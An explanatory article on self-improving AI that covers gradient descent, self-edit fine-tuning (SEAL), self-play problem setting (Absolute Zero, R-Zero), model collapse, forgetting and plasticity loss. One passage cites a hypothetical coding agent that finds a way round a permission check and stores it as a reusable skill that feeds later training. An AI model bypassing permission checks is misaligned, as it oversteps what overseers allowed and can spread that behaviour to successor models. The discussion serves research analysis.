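# Self-improvement and instinct-like judgement in learned systems, compared with current training

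## What a training run does and what self-improvement would add

An AI model such as a chatbot is a very large collection of stored numbers, plus a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. People find good values for the numbers in one long computation, the training run. They then end the run, freeze the numbers and release the model. Self-improvement would change this arrangement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines it as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or of its own outputs, with some evaluator determining what "better" means. The idea goes back to I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. It remained theoretical for decades. Of the 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 that Chen and colleagues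 collected, 74% came out in 2026, though the sample leans towards recent work.

A trained network is also fast. It can use much of what it learned in training in a single pass with no visible reasoning, a little as a doctor recognises a rash. To understand where this quick judgement comes from, and whether a system could keep improving it without people running the process, we first need to know what training does to the numbers in the network.

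### One step of gradient descent

The stored numbers are called weights. The smallest network has a single weight w, and its prediction for an input x is w times x. If w is 1 and x is 2, the prediction is 2. Suppose the right answer is 6. Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the prediction is. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (2 − 6)² = 16.

Training then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For the squared error (wx − 6)², the gradient is 2(wx − 6)x, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a slightly larger w would give a smaller loss. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size (also called the "learning rate") from the weight. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. At the second step, the gradient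 is −9.6, w rises to 2.28 and the squared error falls to about 2.07. The best value of w is 3, and each step covers 40% of the remaining distance.

With a step size of 0.3, the first step would have carried w past 3 to 5.8 and raised the error to 31.36, and further steps would have raised it further. Nothing in the rule prevents this, so somebody has to choose a suitable step size.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network to compute the gradient for all of a large model's billions of weights in one pass. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the run that *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents, this loss ended near 1.7, which corresponds to a typical probability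 of about 18% on the right token.

### What people decide before the run starts

*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) describes the training of models with roughly 1.7 billion weights. The researchers chose the data, which was educational web text in 234 files, with about one document in a thousand held out for validation. They chose the objective, which was to predict the next token, 2,048 times per window of text. They chose the update rule, a refinement of gradient descent called AdamW, and a schedule that raised its learning rate to 0.00015 over the first 2,000 updates, then lowered it along a cosine curve towards 0.00001. They also set the random seed (42). Each update used 262,144 predictions, and the run ended after 381,470 updates, when it reached its budget of 100 billion predictions.

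People also designed the architecture and chose whether the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers would be trainable. The question in the paper's title is whether that table needs to be trainable. So people decided both which of the model's numbers training could change and how it would change them.

Training a model to predict a huge body of text in this way is called pre-training. The resulting model can continue any document but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they show it example prompts with good responses. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a small version that made three passes over the examples and left the prompts out of the loss, so only errors on the response tokens changed the weights.

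The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores instead of copying responses. In the same experiments, the model produced eight answers to each prompt. Suppose two of the eight are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, the update pushes the probability of each correct answer up with a strength of 0.75 and that of each wrong answer down with a strength of 0.25. A small penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, and a cap limits how far one update can shift the probabilities.

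Training stages differ greatly in size. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens and one reinforcement-learning stage that used 29,800 prompts and 1,400 steps, at a learning rate 1/400 of the pre-training peak. Still, improvements in capability come increasingly from work after pre-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report.

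Reinforcement learning is also the first stage in which the model contributes to its own training, because it learns from its own answers. But people still supply the prompts, the scoring and the update rule.

### What a prompt can change

A released model still adapts in a sense, though its weights don't change. If a prompt defines a few invented words and asks for a sentence that uses them, the model will often get the sentence right. This is called in-context learning.

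The activations, a different set of numbers, do change, because the model computes them afresh for each text. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the computation for the current token can use the numbers available at that layer for earlier tokens. The invented words therefore affect all later processing for as long as they stay in the context, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. Each token the model writes also joins the context, so the model can use its own earlier output as notes.

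Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, points out that a second conversation on the same topic starts with no trace of the first, unless the product includes a memory system that stores notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The comparison fits a model without a memory system. It fits less well when the model has stored notes, although these change only what the model can look up and not how it processes information.

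### Five questions for comparing systems

The word "self-improving" covers a model that corrects its draft, a model that trains on its own answers and a program that rewrites its own code. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, offer a notation that covers all three. A system's state S at time t consists of its weights and any memory, skills and tools it keeps. An updater U uses experience to generate candidate changes. An evaluator J guides the choice among them, and the chosen change turns the state at time t into the state at time t + 1. Ordinary training is a special case. In the one-weight example, the state is w, and the only candidate, "add 0.8", is applied automatically.

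Pulling the pieces of that notation apart gives five questions to put to any system:

1. What can change?
2. Who or what writes the change?
3. What accepts it?
4. Does it last?
5. Does the changed system make the next change?

| Question | Ordinary training run | Adaptation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What can change? | The weights | The activations and the text so far |
| Who writes the change? | A gradient computation that people programmed | The model, as it processes the text |
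| What accepts it? | Nothing tests single steps; people judge the finished model | Nothing, unless the user objects |
| Does it last? | Until somebody trains the model again | Until the conversation ends |
| Does the changed system make the next change? | Only in that the next gradient depends on the current weights | Yes, within the conversation |

Whether a change lasts can matter more than the change itself. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same trick for getting round a permission check. One uses the trick and keeps nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, gets high scores with it, and later supplies examples for training a new model.

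Chen and colleagues organize their survey around the question of who or what accepts a change. They use the term "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed, outside evaluator, which describes nearly everything they reviewed. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, so there is no fixed standard to measure it against. In practice, a system can write most of the changes without also deciding which to accept. The survey cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck that kept people involved.

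The fifth question is easy to answer too generously. In the worked example, the changed system did affect the next change, since the gradient went from −16 to −9.6, but the formula stayed the same throughout. Affecting the next change in this way is different from changing the formula itself, or whatever writes the changes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Duan et al. use "structural recursion" for cases where an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement. They reserve "effective recursion" for cases where the revision also produces better successors on a comparable budget, under independent assessment. A system can easily meet the first definition but not the second, by rewriting its own improvement procedure without making it better.

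To show the effect of revising the updater, researchers have to compare the revised version with the unrevised one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for making that comparison under similar conditions, since extra computing power or a better starting model could produce the same gain. A higher score after one round is evidence only about that round.

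Roman Yampolskiy made a similar distinction in a 2015 classification with three levels. The lowest is self-modification that need not improve anything, such as a computer virus scrambling its own code. The middle level is improvement within a fixed framework, which has diminishing returns, and the highest is improvement of the ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on this classification, reports that no deployed system had convincingly reached the highest level as of July 2026.

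### What gradient training resembles

An instinct is a tendency present before an individual has any experience, such as a newborn's turning towards a touch on the cheek. An intuition is a fast judgement learned from experience and made without explicit reasoning, like a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. A habit is a response that repetition has tied to a situation. It can persist after it has stopped being useful, as when a driver bound for the beach takes the exit for the office. *Using Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation in RL to Model Learning Across Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) presents an artificial agent that moves from exploration to habit. The agent has one learner that works within a single lifetime and another that works across lifetimes.

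A language model's quick answer is an intuition if training counts as its experience, but looks more like an instinct if its experience starts at the prompt.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that a model's learning begins at the prompt. He lists four ways in which gradient training differs from human learning. It has separate phases for training and use, it needs several orders of magnitude more text than a person encounters, it cannot pick up a skill from a handful of examples, and training on one skill can wreck another. He concludes that people have been making the wrong comparison, and that pre-training should be compared with human evolution, which was also slow and wasteful, and in-context learning with human learning, which is also quick and efficient.

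He also argues mathematically that, under some assumptions, evolution's expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. In the one-weight network, if we nudge w at random by tiny amounts and keep only the nudges that reduce the error, w drifts up towards 3 without anybody computing a gradient. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) derives the general result for neural networks: in the limit of small mutations, and averaged over independent runs, random mutation with selection is equivalent to gradient descent on the loss. The paper's simulations showed the correspondence for finite mutations too, in shallow and deep networks.

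The mathematics holds up, but it concerns mutations of the weights themselves, whereas biological evolution changes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) pointed out that natural selection works on the architecture, the starting state and the learning rule, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, picked by people. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) reports experiments that used evolution across lifetimes and adjustable synapses within them. Its discussion section notes that gradient descent could instead do the learning within each lifetime, with evolution supplying the initial network.

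A small piece of experimental evidence also suggests that evolution and gradient descent are not interchangeable. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment in which networks went through simulated evolution and were then fine-tuned by gradient descent. The evolved networks learned faster during fine-tuning, and they also learned differently. Ordinary networks learned broad categories before narrow ones, but this pattern changed as the evolutionary phase went on. If evolution were just slow gradient descent, it might have given the networks a head start without changing the pattern. These results come from simulations, though, and a different evolutionary procedure might produce different ones.

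Two more of Buckman's supporting arguments are weaker than they look. Lampinen says that forgetting decreases with model size and with pre-training, and argues that developers could not run pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning one after another if each stage erased the last. Buckman himself raises the other problem, which is that language models have more parameters than human DNA can store and are far more capable at the start of a conversation than a baby. Pre-training resembles evolution in that it comes before the conversation, as evolution comes before a life, but much of what it stores, such as the capital of France, is knowledge people get from school rather than inherit.

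Kitchen (2024), in *A Call for Intrinsic Learning*, accepts that gradient descent is learning but objects that it is extrinsic, a process separate from the system's thinking, whereas in brains learning and cognition are inseparable. He links this separation to current systems' need for large amounts of data and their dependence on human-written text, and wants architectures that build learning into their own dynamics.

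This is correct as a description of the weights. In the worked example, predicting used one formula and changing w used another. But in-context learning already does much of what Kitchen wants, since the same pass that answers the question also takes in the examples, although what it learns is not permanent. Brains also have separate systems. Lampinen lists working memory, episodic memory and synaptic change as distinct, and says that brains differ from networks in how these systems overlap in time, with synaptic change operating on anything from milliseconds to a lifetime. It would still be fair to make the narrower complaint that engineers have put a hard boundary, which brains do not have, between the current conversation and everything else. It is unknown whether removing that boundary would let networks learn from less data. Brains differ from networks in many other ways that could explain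 the brain's efficiency, and Lampinen doubts that lifelong learning is necessary for any particular goal.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes instead considers how people will build artificial general intelligence, by which he means, roughly, a system that can develop an understanding of subjects new to it. He defines the evolutionary story by three features. An outer algorithm searches automatically for an inner one; the outer algorithm does the real design work, so people cannot say how the result operates; and the inner algorithm is the finished intelligence, able to work with the outer one switched off. He thinks the three will not occur together. In his preferred analogy, engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, the training run to a lifetime of learning, and the trained model to the adult.

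His best argument is that automated search suits things that take little compute to run but are too complicated to design by hand, such as a program for recognising trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, but people run them for weeks on supercomputers. If every trial takes months, an outer search gets few trials and can do little more than tune settings that people have already defined.

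He makes a further argument about systems that start out with a lot of knowledge and must then add to it unaided. Knowing the answer beforehand makes any training task easier, so training favours systems that already know the answer over systems that learn it. The developers would also have to solve the same hard problem twice, once in the outer algorithm and once in the inner one.

Readers objected that GPT-3, a large language model, could read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it, an ability that came out of the search without anyone designing it. Another critic cited an automated search that had arrived at a known reinforcement-learning rule. Byrnes replied that the search had contributed at most 104 bits to thousands of lines of human code. He partly conceded the point about GPT-3 but held that such learning could not build new concepts on new concepts indefinitely. People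 wrote the outer rule for present language models, as Byrnes expected, but the ability to learn from a prompt emerged without being designed, as his critics said it could.

Byrnes returned to the issue in 2026, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. The ideas build on one another, since eigenvectors make no sense without matrices, and within one pass the model has only as many steps for this building as it has layers. For each new token, it starts again at the first layer with the same weights, so the textbook material is as unfamiliar as before, whereas a human student's brain would change throughout her studies.

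A respondent on the same page objected that the tokens a model writes carry results back to its early layers. A model could write an explanation suited to those layers, and later passes could build on it, so that stored activations would serve the purpose of new weights. Byrnes answered that an explanation in the context is only more textbook. He grants that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight change but doubts that it can imitate millions. The respondent agrees that the models available at the time would fail the test. They disagree about whether larger models would pass it with enough reinforcement learning on writing useful notes to themselves, and by Byrnes's account nobody has run the experiment.

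## Models that write their own training data and keep learning after release

Byrnes and his critic disagree about notes that stay in a model's context. Developers can also take what a model writes and run gradient descent on it, so that the lesson ends up in the weights and outlasts the conversation. The model then decides what the lesson contains, while the usual update rule still works out the change to each weight. (Systems that write weight changes themselves, without a gradient, are a separate line of work.)

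Part of the motive for having models write their own training data is an expected shortage of human-written text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that developers will have trained frontier models on all publicly available human-written text by 2028. It argues that progress after that will depend on models producing useful training data of their own.

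### SEAL: rewriting a passage in order to learn it

Zweiger and colleagues compare their system, SEAL, to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model's version of the notes is the self-edit, a text that it writes for its own fine-tuning. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and SQuAD, a collection of short encyclopedia passages with questions and answers. The goal was to get a passage into the weights well enough for the model to answer questions about it without having the passage in its context. One round of training went like this:

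1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. It does this five times for each of 50 passages.
2. A script fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list. It uses a low-rank edit, a change to a weight matrix that acts along only a few directions and costs much less than changing every weight.
3. Each copy answers questions about its passage from memory, and GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, grades the answers against SQuAD's. The script repeats the fine-tuning and the test with three random seeds and averages the scores.
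4. For each passage, the script keeps the list whose copy scored best. It discards the copies and fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winning lists, which makes the model more likely to write lists like them.

Training has an inner loop that fine-tunes a copy of the model on one self-edit, and an outer loop that slowly makes good self-edits more likely. The outer loop is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a winning edit scores 1 and any other scores 0. The gradient formula multiplies each edit's contribution by its score, so losing edits contribute nothing and the outer loop amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the winning ones. The researchers first tried two more elaborate reinforcement-learning methods and found the training unstable. They also had to generate new edits in every round, because an edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current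 one.

After two rounds, the model was tested on passages it had not trained on. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly without the passage. For the last column, the model was fine-tuned on 200 passages in one run and then tested on all 974 questions about them.

| Material for fine-tuning | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
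| The passage and implications from the original model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and implications from SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning on the passage alone gained less than a point. The implications written by the original model added another 6.2 points, although they contain little that isn't already in the passage, and the two rounds of reinforcement learning added 7.3 more. How a fact is written in the training data evidently matters a great deal, and a model can learn to write facts in a better form.

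It is less clear how much of this the model worked out for itself. The appendix compares five prompts. When asked to rewrite the passage in several ways, the original model reached 49.4% accuracy without reinforcement learning, which is higher than SEAL's headline result. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 55.6%. Across the five prompts, two rounds of training added between 2.5 and 11.4 points, with the smallest gain for a prompt that asked for a long list of implications. So the training taught the model, among other things, to write more, which a person could also have achieved by asking for it in the prompt.

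The second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Here a self-edit is a choice of settings. A small model with about a billion weights chose which rotations, flips and other transformations would supply extra training examples, how many passes to make over the data and which tokens would count towards the loss. It also chose the learning rate, the step size that people had to set in the one-weight example. The researchers trained the model on 11 puzzles and tested it on 8 others, with five self-edits for each.

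With the example grids in its prompt and no change to its weights, the model solved none of the test puzzles. Self-edits succeeded in 20% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 72.5% (29 of 40) afterwards. But the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and one fixed configuration designed by people solved all eight test puzzles. The model may only have learned roughly that configuration, and the experiment doesn't show that it could fit the settings to each puzzle.

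In both experiments, each self-edit started from the same model. A system that keeps learning after release has to build each edit on the previous ones, so Zweiger and colleagues also gave SEAL a sequence of eight passages, updated the weights after each and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as edits accumulated, though it did not collapse. The test included no check on an edit before it became permanent, and the training had not rewarded the model for keeping what it knew.

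SEAL also needs a lot of computation to train, since scoring one self-edit means fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages needed 750 of these trials and about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. SEAL also needs human-written questions and answers for every training passage, though the researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a 2026 follow-up, the model also writes the template for its self-edits, including the instruction for creating data and the main training settings. The reward is still the change in accuracy on questions that people wrote.

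### Systems that set their own problems

A model can also learn from its own attempts at problems. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes STaR, a 2022 method in which people supply problems and their answers, the model attempts the problems, and developers fine-tune it on the reasoning it wrote when it reached a correct answer.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did away with the problem set. One language model plays two roles, proposer and solver, and the problems are about short computer programs. Take a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item. For the input [1, 2, 3] it returns [2, 1]. The program, the input and the output make up a triplet, and the system gets three kinds of problem by hiding different parts of it:

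- In deduction, the solver has the program and the input and must predict the output.
- In abduction, it has the program and the output and must find an input that fits. Here [1, 2, 9] would be as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- In induction, it has some inputs and outputs and a short description, and must write the program. Further pairs that it hasn't seen test the result.

The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. A problem is valid if the program runs without error, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output twice. Python also checks the solver's answers, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own problem, and the solver can't earn a reward by agreeing with a mistaken proposer.

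To reward the proposer for useful problems, the system has the solver try each one several times. The reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. This favours problems the solver can only just manage, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, and one solved in four out of eight earns 0.5. As the solver improves, an old problem earns less, so the proposer has to find harder ones. The loop can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

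The researchers tested the trained models on standard coding and maths problems unlike those in training. The average score of a 7-billion-weight model specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Most of the gain was in maths, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, while coding rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Training on maths problems chosen by people still worked better for maths. One model trained this way, on 484,000 examples, averaged 45.8.

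The size of the gain depended heavily on the starting model. Within one family, a model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On problems like those it had set itself, the smallest of the family's three models seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones continued to improve. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, less than the 20.5 it reached with human-selected problems. It also occasionally produced chains of thought that the researchers call concerning. The differences in gains suggest that the method brings out and improves abilities the models already had from pre-training. "Zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this last stage of training, because all these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

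Python can't check an answer to a maths problem written in words. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a system for such cases by training two models in turn, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question many times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the challenger's reward as 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the probability of the solver's most common answer. The reward is 1 if the solver splits evenly between two answers, 0.5 if p is 0.75, and 0 if the solver always gives the same answer.

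This formula measures disagreement among the solver's own answers and uses no outside information. If seven answers out of ten contain the same mistake, the mistake becomes the label. Even so, the method worked over the few rounds for which results exist. Huang and colleagues report that a 4-billion-weight model gained 6.49 points on maths benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. They also report that, after three rounds, an 8-billion-weight model had gained 3.81 points on general questions and a 3-billion-weight model 3.65. Majority voting can help because the correct answer will usually win if the model gives it more often than any particular wrong answer. Once the questions are so hard that a particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one, voting will reinforce errors instead. Zweiger and colleagues similarly criticise all methods that use voting or the model's confidence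 as a reward, because the model's present ability to evaluate answers limits them.

Other designs use checks that fall between an interpreter and a vote. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver on questions that require searching for information, and uses an external search environment to tie them to something outside the model. In *Tool-R0* (2026), the problems involve calling software tools, and a frozen copy of the solver cross-checks each problem before it enters the training set. The frozen copy can't drift during the round, but it has the same blind spots as the model in training.

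The reward for the questions matters too. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, which studies models that answer questions about images, sometimes using tools, criticizes R-Zero's formula for measuring only how uncertain the solver is. A blurred photograph might make the solver very uncertain without teaching it anything about when to use a tool.

Liu and van der Schaar would call all of these systems only partly self-improving. They distinguish between an agent that directs its own learning and one that follows a fixed loop designed by people. They place Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, halfway between the two. Voyager chose its own goals and stored new skills as code, and it did better than agents following a curriculum written by experts, but its method of acquiring skills never changed. Absolute Zero is also a halfway case, because the model chooses the problems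 but people chose the reward formula, the three problem types and the update rule. Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops to become less effective as agents improve, and cite evidence that loops stall when a model's ability to solve problems outgrows its ability to check solutions. That is a reasonable worry about R-Zero. It applies less to Absolute Zero, which checks solutions by running code, and this doesn't get harder as the model improves. However, running code can't check answers in every subject.

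### How training on one's own output goes wrong

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the basic danger with a die. Suppose we roll a fair die ten times, never get a 2, and then reweight the die to match the ten rolls. A 2 now has probability zero, so it can never come up again. The chance that at least one number fails to appear in ten rolls is about 73%. Similarly, when a language model trains on its own text, each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous one's output, so rare words, facts and styles tend to disappear first, and the output becomes less varied. Shumailov and colleagues showed this effect in language models and called it model collapse.

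The systems described above train on only a selection of what they produce, which can raise the share of correct examples. Suppose a model writes a correct program 40% of the time, and a filter passes every correct program but only half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, 40 correct and 30 wrong ones get through, so the training set is 57% correct. If the filter instead passes 90% of programs regardless of correctness, 36 correct and 54 wrong ones get through, so the training set is smaller but still 40% correct.

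Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) give a general proof in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* that if a model reviewing its own programs gives essentially the same score to everything it is likely to write, training with the review is mathematically identical to training without it. They worry that models will drift into this condition, because a model whose code gets worse may also get worse at detecting the decline.

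Researchers tested the idea on four small code models over five rounds. In each round, the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection for 3,000 steps. They compared four filters. Two were independent of the model. One accepted any program that compiled, and the other accepted programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. The other two filters relied on the model's own judgement. One kept the quarter of programs the model predicted best, and the other kept the quarter for which the model gave the label "good" the highest probability relative to "bad".

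Every model got worse under every filter. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with thorough tests.

| Model | At the start | No filter, round 5 | Best independent filter, round 5 | Best self-review, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
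| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs checks from outside the model, but their figures support that conclusion only weakly. On HumanEval+, self-review gave the highest final score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, a second set of programming tasks, two of the models had their highest final scores with no filter. The researchers also added 5% fresh, verified data to a run with an independent filter. According to earlier theory, a constant share of real data keeps the drift within bounds, but the model kept only 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% without the fresh data. Some of these differences may be noise, since the follow-up runs used a single random seed.

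The independent filters were also very weak. By the fifth round, the compile filter had raised the share of runnable programs in Qwen2.5-Coder's training data from 33% to 90%, but a program that runs can still give the wrong answer. The experiment did not include the obvious strong check of keeping only programs that pass tests of what they are supposed to do.

Absolute Zero had a check of that kind, and its results were very different. Its 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder model rose from 80.5% to 83.5% on HumanEval+ while learning only from problems it wrote itself. Python computed the right answer to every problem. Reinforcement learning also made wrong answers less likely, whereas Song and colleagues' fine-tuning only trained the model to copy what the filter accepted. The two experiments also differ in model size and much else, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap in results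 is due to the check.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-weight models on their own output for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. They tracked compositionality, the degree to which the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts. Without a filter, compositionality rose and then fell. Filtering the output by success at a task prevented the fall, but filtering at random did not. The researchers relate this to human languages, which become more regular as each generation learns from the last, because regular patterns are easier to pass on, and which stay expressive only because people need to communicate. The initial rise makes these systems harder to test, because an experiment that stopped after the first few generations would have recorded an improvement.

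### Forgetting

A model with a perfect check would still have the problem that SEAL had with its eight passages. The one-weight network from the first section shows why. Training on the input 2 with the right answer 6 brought the weight to 3. If we then train it on the input 1 with the right answer 5, the weight moves to 5, and the network's prediction for the input 2 becomes 10 instead of 6. Gradient descent has reduced the error on the current example, as it should, but its formula has no term for the earlier one. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

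A model with one weight can't fit both examples. A large network usually has some setting of its weights that suits both old and new material, and it tends to find one if it trains on the two together. SEAL lost fairly little when it learned 200 passages in a single run (43.8% against 47.0%). The problem arises when a network learns things in sequence. Developers can mix old data into each new run, but this takes more compute as the old data accumulates, and whoever updates a released model may not have the original data. Lampinen observed that large pre-trained models forget less, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

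In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples. They attribute this to the model learning from its own answers instead of reproducing somebody else's. But reinforcement learning needs a reward, and often only demonstrations are available.

Their method trains the model on its own text without a reward, using the same model as teacher and student. Only the teacher has a demonstration in its prompt. The student writes an answer, and at each token the method compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token. Suppose there are two candidates, and the student gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while the teacher gives them 40% and 60%. The usual measure of the gap is the average logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability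 to the teacher's, weighted by the student's probabilities: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. Training changes the student's weights to reduce this number, so the model gradually learns to do without the demonstration what it could previously do only with it. This is a form of distillation, which can also turn slow reasoning into quick answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that the method consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning, with higher accuracy on new tasks and substantially less forgetting, and that one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. But the teacher can't do better than the model does when given a demonstration. If Byrnes is right that some subjects are too deep to take in from a prompt, the student will have the same limit, at least within one step. It might overcome this limit over many steps, because each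 improved student becomes the next teacher. His linear algebra example would be a good test of this.

*iSDFT* (2026) proposes limiting how far each update goes. In the original method, the student's target at every token is the teacher's full set of probabilities. The paper describes this as the end of a range that most favours new learning, and its own target keeps only a set amount of the teacher's influence. In the example above, the student might aim for something between its own 80% and the teacher's 40%. Developers would have to choose that amount, balancing faster learning of the new task against less disturbance to the old ones.

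A more radical proposal redesigns the network. *Nested Learning* (2025), from researchers at Google, treats a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own stream of information and update rate. In an ordinary language model, the activations change with every token and the weights never change after release. The proposed design adds blocks of memory that update at rates between these extremes. For illustration, one block might change every few hundred tokens and another every few million, so a passing detail would alter the fast block and leave the slow one nearly unchanged. The researchers used this design to build Hope, a model with a component that modifies itself. They report that it improved continual learning and the use of long texts while remaining competitive as a general language model.

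The paper is less hopeful about forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues are. It argues that a network compresses its experience into a limited number of weights, so it has to lose something to make room. On this view, updating at several rates can improve the choice of what gets lost, but no method can prevent loss altogether. SEAL's forgetting probably came from avoidable overwriting, since capacity can hardly be the constraint for a model with billions of weights and eight new passages to learn. Capacity might become a constraint over years of continuous use.

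### Losing the ability to learn

The other obstacle is that a network trained for long enough on one task after another can lose the ability to learn new ones. This is a problem even when forgetting the old tasks is acceptable. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They used standard methods to train networks on long sequences of image-recognition tasks and on reinforcement-learning problems. The networks learned well at first, then more and more poorly, and eventually did no better than a shallow network, which has very few layers.

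One cause is that some units stop learning. A common type of unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Suppose a unit computes x − 10 and training has left it in a part of the network where x is always between 0 and 5. The sum is always negative, so the output is always zero. Slightly changing the unit's weights would still give zero, so the gradient is also zero and gradient descent will never change those weights again. Random starting values make most units respond to some inputs at the beginning of training, but nothing in gradient descent restores that variety later.

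Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a small fraction of the units that the network is using least to new random values. Networks trained this way continued to learn. The researchers concluded that learning indefinitely requires a random component alongside gradient descent. This component is a little like the mutations in Buckman's comparison with evolution.

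Their networks were far smaller than today's language models and started from random weights, so the result may not carry over directly. But the language-model experiments in this section were too short to detect the problem. SEAL made eight edits in a row and R-Zero reported results after three rounds, while Dohare and colleagues needed long sequences of tasks to see the full decline. The remedies for forgetting don't necessarily help, because a network could keep all its old skills by not changing at all, which would leave it with no plasticity.

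### Learning without touching the weights

Both obstacles come from changing the weights repeatedly, so a system can avoid them by keeping its weights fixed and improving its stored notes instead. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Recuris. During a task, the program around the model keeps a list of goals and marks a goal as done only when the result of an action confirms it, regardless of the model's own report. The program uses the list to decide which stored skill to put into the context. After a failure, a second agent identifies the part of the memory responsible and proposes a repair to it.

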